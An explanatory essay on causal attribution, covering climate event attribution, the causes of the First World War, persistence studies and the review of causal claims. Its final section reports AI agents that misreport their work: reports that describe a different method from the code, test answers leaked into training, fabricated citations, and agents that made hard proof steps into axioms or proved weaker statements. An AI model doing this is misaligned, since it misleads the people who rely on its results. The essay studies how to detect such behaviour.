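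A model that passes may still be too wet or too warm overall, so the researchers compare events of equal rarity. For the 2017 floods in Bangladesh, they found that rainfall of 14.2 millimetres a day over ten days occurred about once in 11 years. In one model, the 11-year event was 16.9 millimetres a day, so they used that as the model's threshold.

Finally, they combine the probability ratios from observations and models by averaging their logarithms, so equally precise ratios of 2 and 8 average to 4. They widen the uncertainty if the results differ by more than natural variability can explain, and for the Bangladesh rainfall they widened it by a factor of 3.89. They make no overall attribution if the models and observations show incompatible trends.

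In India, the models Philip and colleagues discuss show a strong warming trend in the hottest afternoon of the year, but observations show none. The models leave out the spread of irrigation, which cools the air, and probably underestimate the effect of air pollution, which blocks sunlight. Someone who relied on the models alone could have blamed emissions for an increase in extreme heat that had not happened.

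### Necessary but far from sufficient

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, distinguish two meanings of "cause". Emissions were necessary for a heatwave if it would not have happened without them. They were sufficient if adding them to a world without the heatwave would have produced it. Under two assumptions, and with the numbers from the first example,

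probability of necessity = 1 − p0 / p1 = 1 − 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.9

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) = 1 − 0.98 / 0.998 ≈ 0.02

So emissions were very probably necessary for this heatwave, but they came nowhere near guaranteeing it in that year. Hannart and colleagues compare this to firing a gun in an apparently deserted place and hitting a person a kilometre away. The person would have been unharmed without the shot, but such a shot almost never hits anyone.

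The first assumption is that no other factor affects both emissions and the event, which holds in a simulation because the researchers set the emissions themselves. The second is that emissions never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have occurred. Hannart and colleagues consider exceptions physically unrealistic for many kinds of event, if all other conditions stay the same.

But weather is chaotic, so a world without emissions since 1850 would have had different weather on almost every day, and some of its heatwaves would have fallen in years when ours had none. Without the second assumption, the formulas give minimum values. The probability of necessity could then be higher than 0.9, and it would be 1 − p0 = 0.998 if the weather in the two worlds were entirely unrelated. That higher figure is little evidence of warming's effect, because anything that reshuffled the weather would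 probably have prevented a rare event in a particular year. The probability of sufficiency would stay at about 0.02.

### What counts as the event

Hannart and colleagues applied their formulas to the summer of 2003, assuming such a summer occurs once in 125 years with emissions and once in 1,250 years without them. This gave a probability of necessity of 0.9 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.0072. They chose these return periods, which make the summer 10 times as likely with emissions, from wide ranges. That ratio of 10 is at the top of the original study's range. With the best estimate of 4, the probability of necessity would be 0.75.

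Hannart and colleagues then changed the event from "a summer this hot in 2003" to "at least one such summer in 200 years". Over n years, each probability p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so p1 rises to 0.80 and p0 to about 0.15. For this event, emissions have a probability of about 0.8 of being necessary and about 0.8 of being sufficient. This calculation treats the climate as if it had been as warm as in 2003 for all 200 years. They expect that a more realistic calculation would lower both figures, especially the probability of sufficiency.

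The choice of area also affects the probability ratio. Suppose summers have warmed by 1°C everywhere and their temperatures follow a bell curve, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 1°C for the average over a large region and 2°C for a single town. For a summer hot enough that it now has a 1 in 50 chance, the probability ratio is about 18 for the region and just under 4 for the town. The town's ratio is lower because the same warming is smaller relative to its usual variation.

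Researchers can also choose different thresholds for the same summer. According to Hanlon, Stone and colleagues (2006), in *Attribution of changes in extreme weather risk*, the average temperature in the summer of 2003 was 2.3°C above normal, well over the 1.6°C threshold that defined the event in the first study. *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave* (2014) used both thresholds. The expected frequency of summers above the lower threshold rose from two a century in the early 2000s to two a decade. The expected interval between summers as hot as 2003 fell from thousands of years in the late twentieth century to about a hundred years.

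Results for deaths can vary even more between places. McSweeney (2016), in *Study links heatwave deaths in London and Paris to climate change*, reports that human influence accounted for an estimated 506 of the 735 heat deaths in Paris that summer (69%) and 64 of the 315 in London (20%). None of these definitions is wrong, but a reader needs to know which one an attribution uses and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results.

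### Why this counterfactual is easier to check

Nobody can observe p0, just as nobody can observe an economy in which the central bank made a different decision. But much of what goes into a climate simulation can be tested separately. Laboratory measurements show how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat. It absorbs heat in the same way regardless of government policy, so the Lucas critique, that old economic data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, does not apply to it. Weather forecasters use many of the same equations of motion and can check their forecasts against the weather every day.

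Research groups in different countries have built separate climate models, so scientists can check whether a result depends on one group's choices. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the models share ideas and sometimes code, and so can share errors. Scientists can also simulate past climates, such as the last ice age, and compare the results with traces in ice and sediment. Hannart and colleagues caution that there are few such episodes, and that estimates of the climate at those times and of its causes are very uncertain.

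Climate models can be checked against later warming. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten projections were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 when the team allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Few claims about the effects of interest rates have passed a comparable test. However, this tests only average global warming, and a model can get that right and still be wrong about rare heatwaves in one region.

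### Limits for rain, storms and poorly recorded places

Attribution is usually most reliable for heat over large areas. It is harder for rainfall because, although air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, the amount of rain also depends on how storms form and move. Philip and colleagues report that extreme rainfall like that in Louisiana in August 2016 had become 2.8 times as likely since 1900 (interval 1.7 to 3.8) and 17% more intense (interval 10% to 21%). Since the world had warmed by about 1°C, the extra moisture alone would explain less than half of the 17% central estimate. Stronger storms could explain the rest, but so could influences other than emissions.

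These estimates came from 19 stations with at least 80 years of records each. Nearby stations often record the same storm, so the 19 provided only about as much information as eight independent ones.

Storms also require more detailed models. A model that divides the world into squares 200 kilometres wide cannot represent the 25-kilometre features of a tropical cyclone, and simulating short, violent downpours typically requires squares about one kilometre wide. Other factors can also influence wind. For winter storms in Europe, changes in the roughness of the land surface, which slows the wind, appear to matter much more than climate change.

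Where records are poor, researchers may be unable to do a study. World Weather Attribution (2024), in its report on ten deadly events, notes that some of the deadliest events since attribution began have never had an attribution study. One is Cyclone Nargis, which killed more than 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. The published studies therefore can't show how much harm climate change has done worldwide.

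### Storylines

The probability approach treats an event as one of a class. The storyline approach starts from the weather pattern that actually occurred, such as an area of high pressure that stayed over a region for a week, and estimates how much hotter it was because of climate change. It works well for explaining one event but does not estimate how often such events happen.

For an event that requires a particular weather pattern, the two approaches are related:

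probability ratio = (change in how often the pattern occurs) × (change in how often the pattern brings such heat)

Suppose warming makes this pattern half as common but eight times as likely to bring extreme heat. The probability ratio is then 0.5 × 8 = 4. A storyline study would miss the halving because it takes the pattern as given.

The two approaches can also seem to contradict each other when both are right. In the large-region example, the summer was about 3°C warmer than the old average, and warming contributed 1°C of that. A storyline study would attribute about two-thirds of the excess heat to natural variability, while a probability study would report that such summers had become 18 times as likely.

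Philip and colleagues warn of a bias when a simulation closely follows the observed weather. Conditions were almost ideal for the extreme event, so nearly any change to them may weaken it. If the event becomes weaker when researchers remove the warming, part of the difference may come from disturbing those conditions. Researchers can check for this bias by also simulating a warmer world. If the event is weaker there too, it is probably affecting the result.

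### Attribution with neural weather models

A neural weather model learns from past weather to make forecasts without solving physical equations. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) explains that GraphCast, one such model, makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input for the next step. Such models usually learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Pangu-Weather, for example, learned from a reanalysis of 1979 to 2017, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026).

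Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues (2024), in *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events*, used the neural model FourCastNet-v2 for storyline attribution. They started one forecast from the observed weather a few days before an event. For the counterfactual, they started a second forecast from the same weather minus the changes in temperature and moisture since 1850–1900, as estimated by ten physical climate models. They then compared the two forecasts.

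For the heatwave in Spain and Portugal in August 2018, the forecasts with human influence were about 1.5°C warmer, which agrees well with an earlier attribution study. For Hurricane Florence, human influence lowered its central pressure by 2 to 3 hectopascals, which means a stronger storm. For storm Ciarán in 2023, the pressure was about 1 hectopascal lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pangu-Weather gave broadly similar results for all three events.

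The agreement on the heatwave is encouraging, but it partly follows from the setup, because physical models supplied the change in the starting conditions and the neural model only forecast how the weather would develop from there. For Florence, the neural model also underestimated the storm's strength by 10 to 20 hectopascals, several times the effect attributed to human influence. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes this error only if it is the same in both climates. Unlike the ordinary forecast, the counterfactual one cannot be checked against the weather a few days later.

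Neural models are also much faster than physical ones, which makes it easier to estimate the probability of rare events. Hannart and colleagues note that researchers typically have only 10 to 100 runs of a physical model. If an event has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in each run, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in any of 100 runs. In 10,000 runs it would occur about 20 times, enough to estimate p0 with a standard error of a little over 20%. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) develops AI stand-ins for climate models to estimate such probabilities. More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct any error in the model itself.

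### A climate the model never saw

A neural model that forecasts well in today's climate may do badly in a climate it was not trained on. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves*, warn that most AI weather models tend to drift back towards the climate of their training data. In an attribution study, this drift could make the counterfactual weather too similar to the actual weather, so that the study understates the effect of emissions.

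Duan and colleagues tested NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for the movement of air with learned components, on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. NeuralGCM reproduced the heatwave well, although the event was not in its training data. They then simulated the same weather pattern in the warmer climate expected around 2050 and compared the results with those of E3SM, a physical climate model.

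E3SM and NeuralGCM agreed closely when E3SM started with today's soil conditions. But when E3SM started with the soil conditions expected in 2050, its temperatures were much higher, outside the range of NeuralGCM's simulations. Dry soil heats the air more because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. NeuralGCM has no separate model of the land and had learned this relationship only from the recent past. NeuralGCM did not drift back to its training climate, so checking only for drift would have missed the problem.

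E3SM is an imperfect reference because physical models give different estimates of how strongly soil affects heat. The comparison also tested a warmer climate, whereas attribution usually requires a cooler one. NeuralGCM's speed still makes it attractive. It ran one simulation in two minutes on a single graphics processor, while E3SM took 45 minutes on eight conventional processors.

In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) trained several machine-learning models to predict whether a California wildfire between 2003 and 2020 would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. They then ran the models on the same days with pre-industrial conditions. The models predicted actual fires about equally well, but on 67% of the days with extreme growth, their estimates differed on whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. As with the three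 economic models that gave identical forecasts, predictive accuracy could not show which model was right.

After averaging over many fires, every model showed that climate change had increased the risk, and the highest estimate of the risk ratio was only 1.18 times the lowest. Chou and colleagues estimated that human-caused climate change accounts for 17.5% of the current risk of extreme fire growth, with an interval from 9.7% to 27.0%. They recommend reporting such averages instead of results for single events. Someone with a stake in the answer could otherwise pick whichever model gives the desired result for a particular fire.

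They also created artificial data in which they knew the true effect. A common measure of how well a model separates extreme days from others was only weakly related to its error in attribution. How closely the model's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of extreme growth was a better guide. The correlation between this second measure and the attribution error was 0.76 for the pre-industrial climate, but 0.36 for a much hotter climate at the end of this century. Without correction for the models' errors, the intervals contained the true pre-industrial effect 25% of the time. The better of two correction methods raised this to 68%, so even a corrected interval from this kind of analysis may be much too narrow.

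One remedy is to train the model on many simulated climates. In 2024 Jared Trok and colleagues trained neural networks on physical climate simulations to predict temperature from the day's weather pattern and the average global temperature. They could then keep the weather pattern of a real heatwave and lower only the global temperature. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (Loer and Schillinger, 2026) also uses a model trained on climate simulations, and tests its predicted range of temperatures against simulated counterfactuals. This is a fair test of whether a neural model can imitate a physical one in a different climate. But if the physical model leaves out irrigation in India, the neural model will learn the same mistake and still pass the test.

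Real weather can provide an independent check. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares three AI models with the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022, a year none of the AI models had trained on. It evaluates all the models in the same way because earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Records test whether a model can predict something more extreme than its training data, but the records in 2022 still occurred in a climate similar to the one the AI models had trained on.

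A closer test would be to train a neural model only on recent decades and have it forecast the heatwaves of the 1950s and 1960s, when the world was more than half a degree cooler. Like attribution, this would require the model to work in a cooler climate than the one it learned from, but researchers could compare its forecasts with measured weather. Those decades were still warmer than pre-industrial times, though, and their observations are sparser than recent ones.

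## Causes of single historical events

Climate scientists can run a model of the atmosphere thousands of times with and without human emissions, but historians have no comparable model of Europe in the summer of 1914. On 28 June, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Some historians say the shooting caused the war, while others blame decisions in Berlin, Vienna or St Petersburg.

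A claim that a shooting or a decision caused the First World War usually means that without it, the war would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that there are only two ways to support such a claim. A historian can compare 1914 with other crises, only some of which led to war, or argue about what would have happened in 1914 without the supposed cause. Comparison works badly when there are few similar crises and many possible causes, and Fearon lists more than twenty causes that scholars have proposed for this war.

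If a cause is anything without which an event would not have happened, too many things count as causes. Pascal suggested that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, because Mark Antony might not have fallen for her. Yet nobody concludes that her nose caused the First World War. One of Fearon's remedies is to require that a cause also made the outcome noticeably more likely. Cleopatra's nose does not meet this requirement, because almost none of the histories that could have followed from it include a war in 1914.

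Whether the assassination of Franz Ferdinand caused the war also depends on what counts as the event. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, asks whether "no war" means no Austrian attack on Serbia or no world war, and whether it covers only that summer or several years. Suppose Europe was so tense that each year had a 20% chance of a crisis setting off a general war. Without the assassination, the chance of such a war within ten years would still have been 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The assassination would then explain why the war came in 1914, but hardly why Europe had one at all. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, made a similar point about the attack on an American base at Pleiku that preceded escalation in Vietnam. He said "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another comes along.

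### Rules for imagining a different past

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed criteria for separating plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones, and Levy has since revised them. The best-known criterion is to change as little of the actual history as possible. Supposing that Princip missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand requires only a small change, since he could easily have missed and a bomb had already failed to kill the archduke that day. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point for asking whether the Cold War was avoidable, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the result to democracy.

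Historians also try to consider only options that people had at the time. Niall Ferguson accepts only alternatives that contemporaries considered and wrote down. Levy finds this too strict, since people don't record everything and some records are lost. In his view, a historian may imagine leaders choosing an option they overlooked because a message never reached them, but not one they ignored because they could not afford it.

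The third rule is to trace the consequences only a short way. If each step in a chain of events has a 90% chance of following from the one before, a chain of ten steps has only a 35% chance of happening as described. For a chain that starts in 1914, a claim about August of that year is therefore far more likely to be right than one about 1939.

Even a small change can bring others with it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. Had they understood how strong defence was, he argued, they would have felt less pressure to mobilise and had more time to correct mistakes. Scott Sagan replied that armies suited only to defence could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies. Germany might have lost Austria-Hungary to Russia,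 for instance, and smaller wars might have become more likely. The dispute is about whether the imagined change could have occurred while the other facts in the argument stayed as they were. James Fearon calls this condition cotenability, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

These rules exclude careless arguments, but careful historians can still disagree. Richard Ned Lebow concludes that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. Paul Schroeder concludes that avoiding the war would have taken too many changes, each too difficult. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so both have to rely on general theories of how governments behave. If an AI system argues fluently for either view, a reader can test the argument by asking what else would have changed and whether each of those changes would have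 made war more or less likely.

Evidence from other cases can support some of the general theories. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so the comparison is a natural experiment. The successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of changes in political institutions. This is good evidence that individual leaders can matter, but it doesn't establish how much the archduke's death mattered.

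### Process tracing

Historians can also look for direct evidence of how the First World War came about. Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* describes the dispute that began in the 1960s when the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that leaders in Berlin had started a premeditated war. Few historians fully agreed, but by the 1980s most accepted that Germany bore a larger share of responsibility than the other great powers.

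The main rival explanation is that several governments each took risks without planning a general war. Austrian leaders welcomed a war against Serbia. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, wanted a diplomatic victory but was prepared to risk war to get it. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) takes this view. Mombauer, introducing a discussion with Clark, summarises his position as finding no "smoking gun" in the hands of any one country's leaders.

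Both explanations fit the fact that war broke out, so historians have to tell them apart by examining the steps that led to it. If Fischer was right, there should be signs of a decision before the assassination, and if Clark is right, there should be signs that governments were improvising and expected others to back down. Searching for such evidence is called process tracing.

Political scientists use the term hoop test for a search for evidence that an explanation requires. If Berlin wanted war, it must at least have been willing to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and in early July it did promise Vienna full support, the so-called blank cheque. Fischer's explanation passes the test but gains little support from it, because a reckless government that hoped for a short local war would have made the same promise. If the records had instead shown Berlin restraining Vienna all month, his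 explanation would have been very hard to defend.

In the technical sense, a smoking gun is evidence that would be surprising unless the hypothesis were true. A genuine order from May 1914 that set a date for war would strongly support Fischer's hypothesis. Failing to find one would not refute it, because leaders can plan a war without writing down the date, and officials can destroy documents.

Real evidence is usually less clear. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military chiefs. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and should come soon, while Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months, which would have ended in June 1914. The historian John Röhl treats the meeting as important evidence that Germany planned the First World War. But Admiral Müller, who was there, wrote in his diary that it had achieved almost nothing. Critics add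 that Germany did little afterwards to stockpile food or raw materials. The lack of stockpiling would be strong evidence against a plan for a long war but weaker evidence against a plan for a short one, and many German leaders expected a short war.

### How much should one document change your mind?

Historians can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should count. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30% chance that the German government had decided on war before the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. She then finds a letter from May 1914 in which the German chancellor tells a colleague to expect war that summer. She estimates a 40% chance of finding such a letter if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the letter is eight times as likely if the hypothesis is true.

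new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

new odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.40 / 0.05) ≈ 0.43 × 8 ≈ 3.4

new probability = 3.4 / (1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.77

The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody can measure directly.

| Chance of finding the letter if the hypothesis is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 8 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.63 |
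| 20% | 2 | 0.46 |

Two competent historians could easily choose 2% and 20%, and would then disagree about whether the hypothesis was almost certain or a little less likely than not. Reading the chancellor's letters from 1911, 1912 and 1913 can help narrow the range. If he predicted war every spring, his letter from 1914 means little. The earlier letters work like a negative control, since no general war followed in those years.

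An AI system could help by reading all of those letters quickly. It could also supply the likelihoods, but it would have learned them partly from historians who were arguing for one side. A reader should ask for the calculation with a range of likelihoods, and for the reasons behind each. If several AI systems give different numbers, that is a sign of real uncertainty.

A historian can also easily count the same evidence twice. A second letter, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise the probability from 0.77 to about 0.96. But if its author only repeated what they had read in the first letter, the probability should stay at 0.77. Similarly, an AI system that collects fifty books citing the same letter should count them as one piece of evidence.

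### Archives that interested parties kept

The first historians to study the outbreak of war in 1914 worked mostly from documents that governments had chosen to publish. Mulligan (2016), in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, reports that the German Foreign Office published over forty volumes in the 1920s but left out some of the Kaiser's revealing marginal notes and falsified other documents. Harold Temperley, who worked on the British collection, admitted, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, had no wish to defend the tsar's foreign policy and published papers that incriminated his government.

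Suppose two governments each wrote 50 incriminating documents. A hostile successor publishes 40 of the first government's documents, and loyal editors publish 5 of the second's. A historian who counts documents will find eight times as much evidence against the first government, although the two behaved equally badly. An AI system trained on the published documents would have the same problem, however thoroughly it read them.

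Selection also affects what historians can conclude when they find nothing. In the earlier example, finding no letter in a complete archive should lower the probability from 0.3 to about 0.21. If officials had burned nine out of ten such letters, the probability should fall only to 0.29. A historian therefore needs to know who kept the archive and what they threw away before drawing any conclusion from the absence of a document.

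The collections also influenced which causes historians looked for. Most came from foreign ministries, so historians paid less attention to generals and business interests. Many volumes began in the 1870s, which encouraged the view that decades of rivalry had made war likely. An AI system today has a further limit, because it can usually read only what someone has scanned.

### Moralising gods and missing data

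Some researchers study many societies at once instead of explaining a single event. Their errors can be larger in scale but easier to find.

According to one theory, belief in moralising gods, which punish people for wronging one another, helped strangers cooperate and so allowed large, complex societies to develop. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested this using records of 414 societies from 30 regions in Seshat, a databank of coded facts about past societies. They found that moralising gods usually appeared after the largest increases in social complexity, too late to have caused them.

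Bret Beheim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that about 60% of the entries on moralising gods were blank, because nobody had evidence either way. The original analysis had treated every blank as a society without moralising gods. But people without writing leave few traces of what they believe. Suppose a society grew quickly around 500 BCE, began writing in 300 BCE and first mentioned a punishing god in 250 BCE. The belief could be centuries older than the growth, but filling the earlier blanks with "absent" makes it appear to come afterwards.

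When Beheim and colleagues stopped treating the blanks as absences, the original conclusion no longer held. They posted their criticism within months, but Whitehouse and colleagues did not retract the paper until July 2021. They maintained that a corrected analysis still supported their main finding, and later published new studies with revised data. The retraction shows only that this analysis could not establish whether the gods came first.

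### Kelly's test with random maps

Also in 2019, the economist Morgan Kelly examined persistence studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. These studies claim that events centuries ago still affect places today. One such claim is that areas that lost more people to the slave trade are now poorer. The studies often report very strong statistical results.

Kelly suspected that many of these results were too strong because neighbouring places resemble one another. Suppose a study covers 100 districts in ten valleys, and all the districts within a valley are identical. The study has only ten independent observations, so its standard error should be √10 (about 3.2) times what the usual formula gives. An estimate that seems to be 4 standard errors from zero is then only about 1.3 away, which could easily be chance.

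To see how much this mattered, Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with spatial noise, which is random numbers that vary smoothly across a map, as temperature does, but have no connection with history. In most of the studies, the noise often explained modern conditions better than the real historical variable had. A strong statistical result in such a study is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, though the slave trade may still have had a lasting effect.

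Critics could find both problems without knowing the true answer. They had the data, and Seshat marked missing entries as missing, so anyone could check how the analysis had treated them. Kelly's test works on any study that maps one variable against another. Some critics also had a motive to look for errors, since Beheim's co-authors included leading supporters of the theory that the *Nature* paper rejected. An AI system could run both checks on every new paper of this type. It would have more difficulty finding an entry that was wrong because a researcher had misread an inscription, since catching that error would take someone who knows the language and the period.

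### Tests of AI systems on history

In 2024 Jakob Hauser and colleagues used the Seshat databank to test seven language models. Each question required a model to classify a feature of a past society as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the models did worse on sub-Saharan Africa than on many other regions. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it tests whether a model can distinguish direct evidence from inference, which matters because Seshat has so many gaps.

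HistBench, a 2025 test, has 414 questions, some of which require reading manuscripts or interpreting images. GPT-4o with web search answered 18.6% correctly, and an agent that added specialised research tools to the same model answered 27.5% correctly on its first attempt. GPT-4o was already a year old, so these scores are better evidence of the tools' value than of what AI systems can do now.

Later in 2025 the historian Mark Humphries gave an unreleased Google model a page from a merchant's account book of 1758. One entry recorded a loaf of sugar as "145", with a price of 1 shilling 4 pence and a total of 19 shillings 1 penny. The model worked out that 145 meant 14 pounds 5 ounces. Anyone can check this by converting the amounts to pence. There were 12 pence in a shilling, so the price was 16 pence a pound and the total was 229 pence. Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14.3125, which is exactly 14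 pounds 5 ounces.

This is impressive historical reasoning, and it could be checked against the total at the end of the line in the account book. There is no such total for checking a claim about why the German chancellor took a risk in July 1914. None of these tests measured whether AI systems judge causes well, because historians have no agreed answer key for causes.

### Language models that stop in 1913

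People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand. Levy calls this hindsight bias and notes that considering alternative outcomes can reduce it. An ordinary language model has been trained on a century of books about the First World War, and a prompt telling it to disregard them can't remove their influence.

Researchers have therefore trained models only on texts written before a certain date. In 2025 Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues in Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of small models with cut-off dates of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1913 model's training data was meant to contain nothing about the assassination or the war. A historian could ask that model how likely a European war was, or what would happen if someone murdered the heir to the Austrian throne.

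Answers from a language model trained on text up to 1913 would be evidence of what people expected, but they would not test what would have happened if Princip had missed. A climate model can simulate a world without emissions because it contains equations that scientists have tested separately. The language model contains patterns in what people wrote, so running it a thousand times without an assassination would produce a thousand stories that a writer of the time might have told. Those writers could all have been wrong about the chance of war, and most had never seen the generals' plans.

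If the model usually predicts peace, Lebow could say that this supports his view that the war depended on an unlikely event. Schroeder could reply that the writers had failed to notice how unstable Europe was. The model gives no way to choose between them. Accurate forecasts of thousands of other events after 1913 would not be enough either, because, as the economic models show, models with identical forecasts can imply different effects.

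A model of this kind can help with the earlier steps. It could suggest options that people discussed at the time but later historians forgot, and a historian could look for these in the sources. It could also help estimate how common predictions of war were in peaceful years, and so how surprising the chancellor's letter would be. Its answers would reflect the people who published, who were more educated and more often men than the general population.

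It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a model's training data. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. They reported that an earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Later text can get in when scanned books have the wrong date or old texts have modern introductions. A model trained on text up to 1913 could learn about the First World War from a single footnote that an editor added in 1925.

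### When an archive opens

A newly opened archive is one of the few outcome checks historians have. In 1918, for example, a Swedish newspaper published papers by Prince Lichnowsky, Germany's former ambassador in London. They supported the view that German leaders had been ready to risk war with Britain. But Lichnowsky was also defending himself against the charge that he had misunderstood British policy, so his account needed checking too.

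The diaries of Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, were published in 1972. Afflerbach describes them as a key document on the July crisis, quoted in every account of it. But other historians questioned whether Riezler had rewritten the entries for July 1914, which survive on loose sheets. If he had, the diaries would be much weaker evidence of what the chancellor thought before the war began.

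Even a complete and genuine archive could show only what people did, knew and intended. It could establish that the German government had decided on war in May, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. A document can therefore refute an explanation by showing that one of its steps never occurred, but it cannot directly confirm its counterfactual claim.

Historians could make better use of these rare checks by writing down their predictions first. The British government releases many of its files after about twenty years. Before a release, historians and AI systems could each list the documents they would expect to find under each rival explanation and give each document a probability. Someone independent would then score the predictions against the files. Unpublished files are unlikely to be in an AI system's training data, which removes much of the hindsight problem. The organisers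 would still need a list of the files the government had withheld or destroyed, because a missing document would otherwise count as a wrong prediction.

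## Reviewing a claim when no outcome will arrive

Historians can sometimes test a causal claim against a newly found archive. Most causal claims never get even that test, but someone still has to decide whether to act on them. A reviewer can check four things: whether the data and code support the text, whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the result, and whether the assumptions are true.

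Suppose an AI analyst submits a paper on the useless treatment from the first worked example. Nobody recorded lifestyle, so the paper reports that 8% of treated people died, compared with 17% of untreated people, and concludes that the treatment saves lives.

### Do the data and code support the text?

The reviewer can rerun the code, recount the deaths and check whether the code does what the text describes. She needs no medical knowledge for this, and an AI system can do much of it.

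In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI auditor called ReAgent on machine-learning projects by AI agents. Each project was supposed to include a report and the code behind it. Of 188 projects, 92 were impossible to check, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. Shen and colleagues audited the other 96 themselves, with some help from AI models, and found that 28 had at least one mismatch between report and code. The most common problems were code that used a substantially different method from the one in the report (10 cases) and test answers that had leaked into training or tuning (7 cases). One project claimed to have improved results on a standard test of causal methods by adding propensity scores, but its code made a different change.

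Rerunning the code would not have caught all of these mismatches. It reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but eight of those had a mismatch. An agent can describe one method, use another, and report the second method's results accurately.

ReAgent both reads and runs the code. It caught 23 of the 28 faulty projects and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Codex, a general coding agent with the same underlying model, caught 19 but wrongly flagged 47. False alarms take time, but a person can usually settle one by looking at the code. All the projects came from a single system for machine-learning research, so the rates may differ in epidemiology or economics.

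Many AI systems don't release enough material for this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

Human experts also miss errors of this kind. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 citations made up by AI systems in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Only about 1% of accepted papers were affected, and reviewers may have caught made-up citations in others. But 66 of the 100 citations were complete fabrications, which software could have found by looking them up. Ansari recommends checking every submission this way.

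The paper on the useless treatment would pass. Its counts are right, its code does what the text describes, and its references exist.

### Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions?

A causal paper argues that if certain assumptions hold, a formula gives the effect. A computer can now check part of that argument. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, an author writes out every step of a proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

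*Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes CausalSmith, a system in which AI agents propose new theorems about causal inference and prove them in Lean. The agents build on a library of 8,179 machine-checked definitions and theorems, including results on backdoor adjustment and difference-in-differences. Of 144 recorded runs, 14 produced an accepted result, 59 produced a sound result that was not new enough, and 71 failed.

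Lean can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended claim. In one run, an agent declared the hardest steps to be axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In another, the AI model changed an assumption and so proved a weaker statement than the one in its paper. Software can find unwanted axioms, but deciding whether a formal statement means the same as an English one takes judgment. CausalSmith uses AI models for that judgment, so this part of the check is less certain than the proof itself.

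Even a proof of the right statement would not expose the error in the treatment paper. The paper relies on the theorem that if no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and death, the difference between the two death rates is the effect of the treatment. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this theorem. But the theorem does not apply here because lifestyle affects both treatment and death, and Lean cannot check whether people who take medicines also tend to exercise.

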